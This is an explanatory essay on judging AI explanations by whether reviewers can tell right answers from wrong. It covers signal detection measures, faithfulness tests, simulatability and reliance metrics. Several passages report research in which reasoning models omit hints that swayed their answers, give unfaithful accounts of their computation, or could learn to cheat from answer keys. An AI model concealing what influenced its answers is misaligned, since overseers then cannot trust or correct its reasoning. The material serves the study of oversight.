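# Judging AI explanations by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong

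## Reviewing AI answers and scoring the reviewer

An AI explanation is anything an AI system provides with an answer to support it, such as a paragraph of reasoning, highlighted words, or a similar past case. Many experiments on explanations have used classifiers, which are programs that sort images or records into categories. Others use language models, which write the answer and the argument for it in the same fluent prose. In both cases, a person reads the result and has to decide what to do with it. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good, and much of the disagreement is about how much that decision should count and how to score it.

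The reviewer is the person who sees an AI system's answer, usually with an explanation, and accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "AI-as-advisor" and describe it as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. The ten datasets they gathered include dermatologists making decisions about skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and members of the public judging whether a video is a deepfake or whether an offender will be rearrested.

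Often the reviewer could not have produced the answer. In one of those datasets, people try to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes that paid workers wrote. Without help they got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing, while the AI got 87%. A reviewer in that position gains very little by redoing the task as a check, and has little to judge by except the answer and whatever came with it.

Four kinds of explanation are most common. Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as the words that led a classifier to label a hotel review fake. Similar examples are cases like the current one whose right answers people already know. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification given after the answer is fixed.

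Reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations can read alike. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write both for the same answers. One question was which country on a chart finished with the second-lowest GDP per capita. Both texts refer to the right-hand end of the chart, place Pakistan at the bottom and Ethiopia just above it, and conclude that the answer is Ethiopia. A reader can't tell from the wording which text was written before the answer and which was written after.

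The case matters beyond the individual decision because people supervise AI largely through reviewers. Legislation often requires effective human oversight, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out, although the research on whether oversight works is mixed. Developers also use human judgments to train models. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the kind of answer they approved more likely. A person whose judgments feed back into the system in this way is an overseer. If overseers approve wrong answers whenever the explanation reads well, training makes such answers more likely. AI models now do some of this judging too, in both training and evaluation, and several of the cleanest experiments on explanations have used AI judges instead of people.

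### Four outcomes and two numbers

A review has four possible outcomes: the reviewer accepts a correct answer (a hit), rejects a correct answer (a miss), accepts a wrong answer (a false alarm) or rejects a wrong answer (a correct rejection). These terms come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statistics and the study of perception converged on it, as Wixted (2026) recounts in *Signal Detection Theory*. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, in tasks such as saying whether a faint tone had sounded. Here a correct answer corresponds to the tone and accepting corresponds to saying yes, so accepting a wrong answer is a false alarm.

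Two shares hold all the information:

- the hit rate, H: the share of correct AI answers that the reviewer accepts
- the false-alarm rate, F: the share of wrong AI answers that the reviewer accepts

The other two follow by subtraction. The reviewer misses 1 − H of the correct answers and catches 1 − F of the errors.

Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The participant may have an excellent memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes. The test can distinguish these possibilities only if it also includes new faces, and Wixted calls leaving them out a surprisingly common mistake. An experiment that shows reviewers only wrong AI answers has the same flaw. If reviewers accept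 fewer of these answers when they see an explanation, they may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of everything.

The theory separates these two possibilities by assuming that the reviewer forms an impression of how sound each answer is, which can be placed on a scale. Correct answers seem sounder on average, but impressions are noisy, so some wrong answers seem sounder than some correct ones. The impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold on the scale and accepts every answer above it. H is the share of the correct-answer curve above the threshold, and F is the share of the wrong-answer curve above it.

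Discrimination is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the cutoff above which the reviewer accepts an answer. Lowering the cutoff raises both H and F, because the reviewer accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

Both quantities come straight out of the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

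d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z (the inverse of the normal distribution function) turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1 and a share of 16% gives about −1. So d′, pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the curves in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones at all. The criterion c measures how far the line sits from the neutral point midway between the curves. Negative values mean a reviewer who leans toward accepting, positive values one who leans toward rejecting. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, and their values of c then read the other way round.)

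Wixted compares two participants to show why the percentage of right decisions is an inadequate measure. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and so gets 84% right. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and so gets 74% right. Their memories are about equally good, with a d′ of about 2 for both, although most people would say the first has the better memory. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second, who says yes much more easily.

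The two problems need different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a drift in the inspector's criterion, and that the remedies for this drift would fail if inspectors were instead losing their ability to tell good items from bad.

d′ is a pure measure of discrimination only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov find the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. When the widths differ, d′ shifts somewhat with the criterion, but variants of the measure exist for that case. The calculation also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers first adjust such rates slightly toward the middle.

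### An invented example

Suppose a reviewer works through 100 AI answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. With no explanation, the reviewer accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 56 correct answers accepted and 18 wrong ones rejected, or 74 right decisions out of 100. Now suppose the same reviewer judges the same answers with explanation A attached, or with explanation B. (All the numbers are made up, and the fractions of an answer that they imply are averages over many such batches.)

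| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 80% | 92% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 62% | 25% |
| Errors caught (1 − F) | 60% | 38% | 75% |
| All answers accepted | 68% | 83% | 67% |
| Accuracy, 70% of answers correct | 74% | 75.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy, 50% of answers correct | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.71 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.86 | −0.18 |

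Explanation A makes the reviewer more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, as the unchanged d′ shows. The reviewer therefore catches only 38% of the AI's errors, down from 60%. The explanation still looks like a modest success because accuracy rises by almost two points, the reviewer agrees with the AI 83% of the time instead of 68%, and the reviewer would very likely report more trust in the AI if asked.

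Overall accuracy still rises because most of the answers are correct. Explanation A raises the reviewer's accuracy by 12 percentage points on correct answers and lowers it by 22 on wrong ones, so with 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, the gains slightly outweigh the losses. They balance when about 65% of the answers are correct. If only half are correct, explanation A lowers overall accuracy from 70% to 65%, even though the reviewer and the explanation are the same.

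Explanation B helps the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. Its discrimination gain, the reviewer's d′ with the explanation minus the d′ without it on the same answers, is about 0.6, while A's is zero. B also improves accuracy in both batches. But it lowers overall agreement with the AI by a point, so anyone who scored the two explanations by agreement would choose A.

This problem gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If 95 answers in 100 are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is right 95% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the careful reviewer with explanation B. When errors are rare and all mistakes are equally serious, accepting nearly everything is the best policy, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the reviewer to catch errors. Accuracy, agreement and trust can all go up while the reviewer learns nothing about which answers are wrong.

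Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decisions, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and many added ratings of trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis object that a person can put great trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

An experiment with AI models as reviewers found an effect very close to that of explanation A. Cai and colleagues gave 14 models a set of images, each with a question and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation. Without one, the models accepted on average 76.7% of the correct answers and 57.6% of the wrong ones. With a plain post-hoc justification, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%. The criterion moved clearly toward acceptance, by 0.39, while average d′ showed no clear change. Overall accuracy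 fell by less than two points, so looking only at accuracy would have missed most of the damage. Gemma 3-27B even became more accurate overall while catching fewer errors.

The criterion can also move toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations that came with more or less elaborate accounts of the checks behind them. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, and the overseers caught nearly all the errors regardless of the account. But the longer accounts led some overseers to reject more of the correct recommendations. The most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%.

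The direction also varies when the reviewers are people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation from the AI lowered people's criterion by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The criterion here is for saying that a theme is present, which is not quite the same as accepting an AI answer. But here too, the mix of errors changed while neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.

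Berger and colleagues, by contrast, found that people usually kept their own answers when they had first reached a different answer from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong lean toward ignoring the advice. These figures cover only the hard cases, leaving out those where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

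### Overreliance and underreliance

Most of the literature on people and AI describes the same mistakes in other words. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, and Raees and Papangelis, who use the terms in this way, stress that it takes an ability to tell the two apart. The rate of overreliance is then just F, and the rate of underreliance is 1 − H. (More formal measures also take into account what the person would have decided unaided, since accepting an answer one already held is hardly relying on it.)

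In the invented example, explanation A cuts underreliance from 20% to 8% but raises overreliance from 40% to 62%. A study that measured only underreliance would find only an improvement. Explanation B reduces both, to 15% and 25%, which can only happen if discrimination has improved. When one rate falls and the other rises, d′ is needed to tell whether the reviewer has become better at telling right answers from wrong.

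The swap can also go the other way, with reviewers catching more errors but rejecting more good answers, and well-meant rules may encourage this. Article 14(4b) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make the people who oversee them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against this bias may lead people to discount AI outputs too much, and that providers may have an incentive to design for this because overcorrection looks safer. It may well be safer where a missed error would do serious harm. But a warning that only makes reviewers warier produces this swap, because it shifts their criterion without improving their discrimination.

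### Four views of a good explanation

People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about what a good explanation is. Some judge an explanation by its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the answer. Others judge it by the decisions people make with it, and hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A third group judges it by how well people then separate right answers from wrong. This is in keeping with Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and with *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), both of which treat oversight as a problem of signal detection. A fourth group would replace explanations of a recommended answer with something else. The reviewer could explore evidence with no recommendation attached, as in one of the designs that Benk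 and Miller tested. Or the person and the AI could judge separately, with a second person breaking the tie, as Berger and colleagues propose.

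## Judging an explanation by its account of the model

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that is asked whether eagles can fly and answers yes, because all birds can fly. The answer is right, and a reviewer should accept it, but readers of the explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer, the model will say this, and readers will have found a fault that the eagle answer alone could not reveal.

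The main appeal of judging explanations by their faithfulness is that knowing how a model reached an answer is relevant to every case it handles the same way, while accepting or rejecting the answer settles only one case.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, even if it doesn't cover every internal computation. The stated steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must also depend on those steps, and nothing critical may be missing. They add a fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound, but waver on it because a model can reason badly, for example from the claim that all birds can fly, and still describe that reasoning truthfully.

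### What a true account is good for

Developers want such accounts for debugging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. For the inputs in question, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. It had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic. A developer who knows this can look for the same error in other code with misleading names, not only in the one script where a reviewer marked the answer wrong.

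People affected by a decision also need the true explanation, because they may act on it. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that the problem was too much debt, when the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. The applicant would then spend months paying off debt, or contest the wrong thing, and a court looking for discrimination would miss it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

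The general argument goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of unfairness a lender should avoid, so nobody can test for them all. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations when mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that a system works, as with machines that sort post by postcode.

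### Can people predict the model?

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts explanations into a real job. Doctors might diagnose patients with them, while researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, which lets researchers recruit volunteers without special expertise.
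- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score explanations by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

The taxonomy's first level judges an explanation by the work people do with it, so the taxonomy isn't only for those who judge explanations by faithfulness. Most tests of faithfulness belong to the other two levels.

The best-known human-grounded test, simulatability, measures whether a person can predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test with 32 undergraduates and two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records. The students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted again. The change in their accuracy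 is the effect of the explanations. In a second version, called counterfactual simulation, students saw a case and the classifier's output and predicted what it would do with an edited copy of the case.

The test cases included none of the explained examples, because many explanations reveal the classifier's output. The classifier was right on only half of the test cases, so students could not score well by working out the true answer and assuming the classifier would agree.

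Most of the five explanation methods produced no clear gain. LIME, which lists the features that weighed most in a decision, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income records. A method that compares each case with a typical one raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in the counterfactual version.

Language models' explanations have not made it much easier for people to predict what the models will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

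### Planting a hint

Another family of tests changes something in the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the most common version to 12 reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The test runs as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors that option.
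3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint has influenced it.
4. A judge, in this case another AI model, reads the trace and decides whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

Young used 498 questions and collected 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed a model's answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. It was lowest for a hint that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%) and highest for a hint that came from unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4%).

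These percentages are less reliable than they look. When Young scored the same cases by keywords, with a panel of three AI models for the unclear ones, the overall rate was 82.6%. For the professor hint, one method gave 53.9% and the other 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, against 39% in the 2025 experiment whose design Young adapted, and Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints. So the test can show that models often leave out what influenced their answers, but a single "faithfulness rate" for a model means little.

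By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final answers, a gap too large for such quibbles to matter. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint. Reading the trace as well doesn't always reveal it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found no mention in either place in 11.8% of cases.

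Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that any explanation in words leaves things out, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete but otherwise true. When they replaced the reasoning in traces that had failed the test with an ellipsis, the answer changed in many cases, which means the reasoning had affected the answer. They also had models write many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for the two others. This is a fair defense of using traces in research, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who usually sees only one trace and can't learn from it about a cause it leaves out.

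### Where the evidence stands

Hint tests have a further problem, which is that newer models fall for hints less often and leave less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore returned to prediction, with AI models as the predictors. A model judges, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor then guesses what the model will answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

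normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

Mayne and colleagues see this result as encouraging, and it does rule out the idea that the explanations are uninformative. But when they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the replacements helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost less. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from having a sensible argument for the answer, which another model could supply. Only the small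 remainder is evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

Readers also can't easily pick out the parts of a trace that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model's reasoning many times from each point in its trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one trace, two steps with very similar wording raised the possibility of a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges given only the text identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but much less well than was achievable.

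As of late 2026, researchers have not agreed on a test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that two leading kinds of measure are related but asymmetric, so training a model to do well on one doesn't guarantee that it will do well on the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, provided nobody treats them as sufficient without further checks.

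### Asking people whether they like the explanation

Many studies instead ask people how satisfying, helpful or trustworthy they find an explanation. Ratings are appealing because they take one question, work for any kind of explanation, and don't require a known right answer or a second run of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a version of this method, in which people choose the better of two explanations, as a basic check that an explanation seems reasonable to its audience.

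Plausibility is a poor measure of faithfulness. Hase and Bansal's students gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these explanations did not clearly improve the students' predictions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people found a model's explanations and how well the explanations predicted its other answers. They conclude that training models on human approval may not make explanations any truer. Later experiments with language models found that high ratings don't guarantee better judgments of the answers either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a merit of the explanation.

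### True accounts that hide errors, and false ones that prove the answer

Better measurement would not fix a deeper problem with faithfulness, which is that a reviewer can't learn from even a perfect account of the model whether its claims about the world are true. If the question about eagles were about the kakapo instead, the model might answer that it can fly because it is a parrot and parrots fly. If the model did reach its answer that way, the explanation is faithful, short and clear, and a reader could use it to predict the model's answer for any other parrot. But the kakapo is flightless, and a reader who doesn't know that will accept the wrong answer.

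Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found something similar in an experiment with 300 people, who predicted reoffending or income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a rule giving conditions under which the AI very reliably makes that prediction. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but seeing the rule did not significantly change that ability. Such a rule describes what the AI predicts for people of a certain age or education, but doesn't show whether the prediction is right for a particular person.

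Conversely, an explanation can misdescribe the model and still help people check the answer. Barez and colleagues recount how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found a mixture of addition and something like a lookup table, with entries for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school: add the units, carry the one, add the tens. This is a false account of the model's computation but a complete argument for the answer. Six and nine make 15, which gives 5 in the units place and 1 to carry; three, five and one make 9, so the sum is 95. Anyone can check this argument, wherever it came from.

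An unfaithful trace can also lead a careful checker to reject a right answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. A reviewer who notices the error has good reason to reject the final answer, even though it is right.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they distinguish an account of the model's reasoning from a solution that a reader can verify, and say that "it is possible to have either without the other". They add that correctness matters more than understanding the model in high-stakes settings, which is plainly right for a reviewer with one sum to approve.

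### Motives and methods

Defenders of faithfulness can reply that an overseer must decide more than whether one answer is correct. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reasonable person might defend either choice on its own. There is no answer key, so hit rates and false-alarm rates can't be calculated, and the inconsistency shows only when someone compares the stated principle with what the model does next.

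A model can also reach a correct answer by a bad method. A medical model may reach the right diagnosis by relying on a coincidence in its training data, and a model that has seen the answer key may get full marks. A reviewer who accepts both answers has judged them correctly, but an overseer who rewards them encourages the first model to use a method that will fail elsewhere and teaches the second to cheat.

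This reply succeeds, I think most people on the other side would grant, for anyone responsible for a system over many cases.

However, an overseer can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. GPT-5.2's principle seemed fine until someone swapped the pedestrians. Tools for inspecting a model's internals don't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three of them, and none improved its forecasts of how a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. Making the change and rerunning the model did work. Anyone who can do that doesn't have to trust the explanation and can use it to choose which change to try first. A reviewer who has only a single answer and can't rerun the model doesn't have that option.

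## Judging an explanation by the decisions people make with it

A doctor with one patient and one AI recommendation has to make a good decision about whether to do a biopsy, and can't rerun the model on altered versions of the patient's data. Many researchers therefore treat an explanation as a decision aid. It is good if people decide better with it than without it, whether or not it describes how the model works.

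Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) work out this view in detail in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They want researchers to specify the decision an explanation is for before evaluating it. This means listing the available actions, the possible states of the world and their probabilities, and a score for each action in each state. In their example, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not doing one scores something in between, such as 0.5. The value of an explanation is the doctor's average score with it minus the average score without it. Accuracy is the special case in which every right decision scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0.

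They also prove a result that is a good reason to test explanations on people. A program computes the explanation from the case and the AI's prediction, so the explanation contains no information about the right answer beyond what is in those two. An ideal reasoner who had both, and knew how they relate to the truth, would gain nothing from it. A mathematical proof would be useless to such a reasoner too. If explanations help people, it is because people don't use all the information they have, and nobody can find out how much an explanation helps with that by inspecting it. Guo and colleagues regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

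Researchers can also use the ideal reasoner to find out in advance whether an explanation could help much. In one task, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, and none changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

### Doing better than either alone

People with AI help usually beat people without it, but that is a low bar if the AI would have done better still by itself. Complementary performance is the higher bar:

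accuracy of person and AI together > the higher of (accuracy of person alone, accuracy of AI alone)

When the AI is more accurate than the person, it is hard for the two together to do better than the AI alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate this for yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. Each wrong answer the person overrides adds one correct decision, and each right answer they override removes one. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, someone who overrides more than 20 answers will do worse than the AI, even if they correct all 10 of its errors.

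This is why the careful reviewer with explanation B did worse than a highly accurate AI. A real improvement in discrimination doesn't guarantee complementary performance.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 of them. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Providing an explanation made no significant difference.

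One of the experiments used the same interface for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In one task, people identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. In another, people looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

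For *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and code the papers. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding is exploratory, and we would expect the same result if explanations simply led people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

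### Counting changes of mind

A person who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have recognized that it was correct, or may have had the same answer all along. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They ignore the cases where the first answer already matched the advice and compute two ratios from the rest:

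- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to correct advice / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a correct answer / all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose someone judges 40 loan applications and disagrees with the AI on 16. The AI is right in 10 of these, and the person switches to its answer in 4 of those 10, so RAIR is 40%. The person is right in the other 6 and keeps their own answer in 5, so RSR is 83%. With explanations, suppose the person switches in 6 of the 10 and keeps their answer in 4 of the 6. RAIR rises to 60% and RSR falls to 67%. The person now gets 10 of the 16 disputed cases right instead of 9, but only by switching more often. If RAIR is treated as the hit rate and 1 − RSR as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.7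 both with and without explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people and hotel reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers interpret the high RSR without highlights as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But those people also rejected about 70% of the correct advice, so they were mostly sticking to their own answers.

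The highlights may have helped a little. Without them, people switched to correct and wrong advice almost equally often (29.6% and 28.1%), and with them the gap grew to about eight percentage points. But the evidence is thin, because the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant and the lack of a significant fall in RSR doesn't prove that it held steady. People with highlights and AI advice also didn't do significantly better than people working alone.

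In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than giving no explanation.

### What counts as appropriate

Raees and Papangelis show how unsettled this measurement still is. In the 22 experiments they reviewed, all of which had objective measures, they found three notions of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments used the traditional notion, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" notion. The remaining two used a "dominance" notion, which asks whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. The three label the same behavior differently, as four of the eight possible cases show:

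| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

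Someone who gives up a wrong answer to follow correct advice has relied appropriately under one definition but "overrelied" under another. Even experiments that use the same definition often report only overreliance or only underreliance. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

Other definitions apply to the whole set of decisions. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it achieves complementary performance. Schoeffer and colleagues say people overrely when the share of advice they follow exceeds the share that is correct. By that standard, someone who follows 7 out of 10 recommendations from an AI that is right 7 times out of 10 is relying on it to the right degree. That person could still get as few as 4 decisions right, by following all 3 wrong recommendations and overriding 3 correct ones.

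### A benchmark from decision theory

The usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance can also contradict each other. If a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, following the AI more would have helped, which suggests underreliance. But when researchers look at the individual mistakes in such experiments, they often find that people made most of them by accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance.

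Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This ideal sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better overall.
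- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score when free to choose between them case by case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the ideal's score when it must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can still choose the best cases for doing so.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that anyone can gain from choosing case by case is R − R₀. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of that gain:

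reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, so the baseline is 80%. Suppose also that the benchmark is 90%, the constrained benchmark is 88%, and the person with the AI gets 82%. This is complementary performance, but it is only a fifth of the possible 10-point gain. Another fifth was lost because the person sided with the AI too often or too rarely (the reliance loss), and three-fifths because the person sided with it in the wrong cases. A warning to trust the AI less, or more, could recover at most the reliance loss.

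Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants had seemed to overrely on the AI. They found that nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI in the wrong cases, and little from following it too often. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have done barely better than by copying it. Such an experiment can't provide much evidence about complementary performance, however good its explanations are.

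The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data can memorize the answers. This exaggerates how much room people had to improve. The main analysis has this problem, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

### When deference does the work

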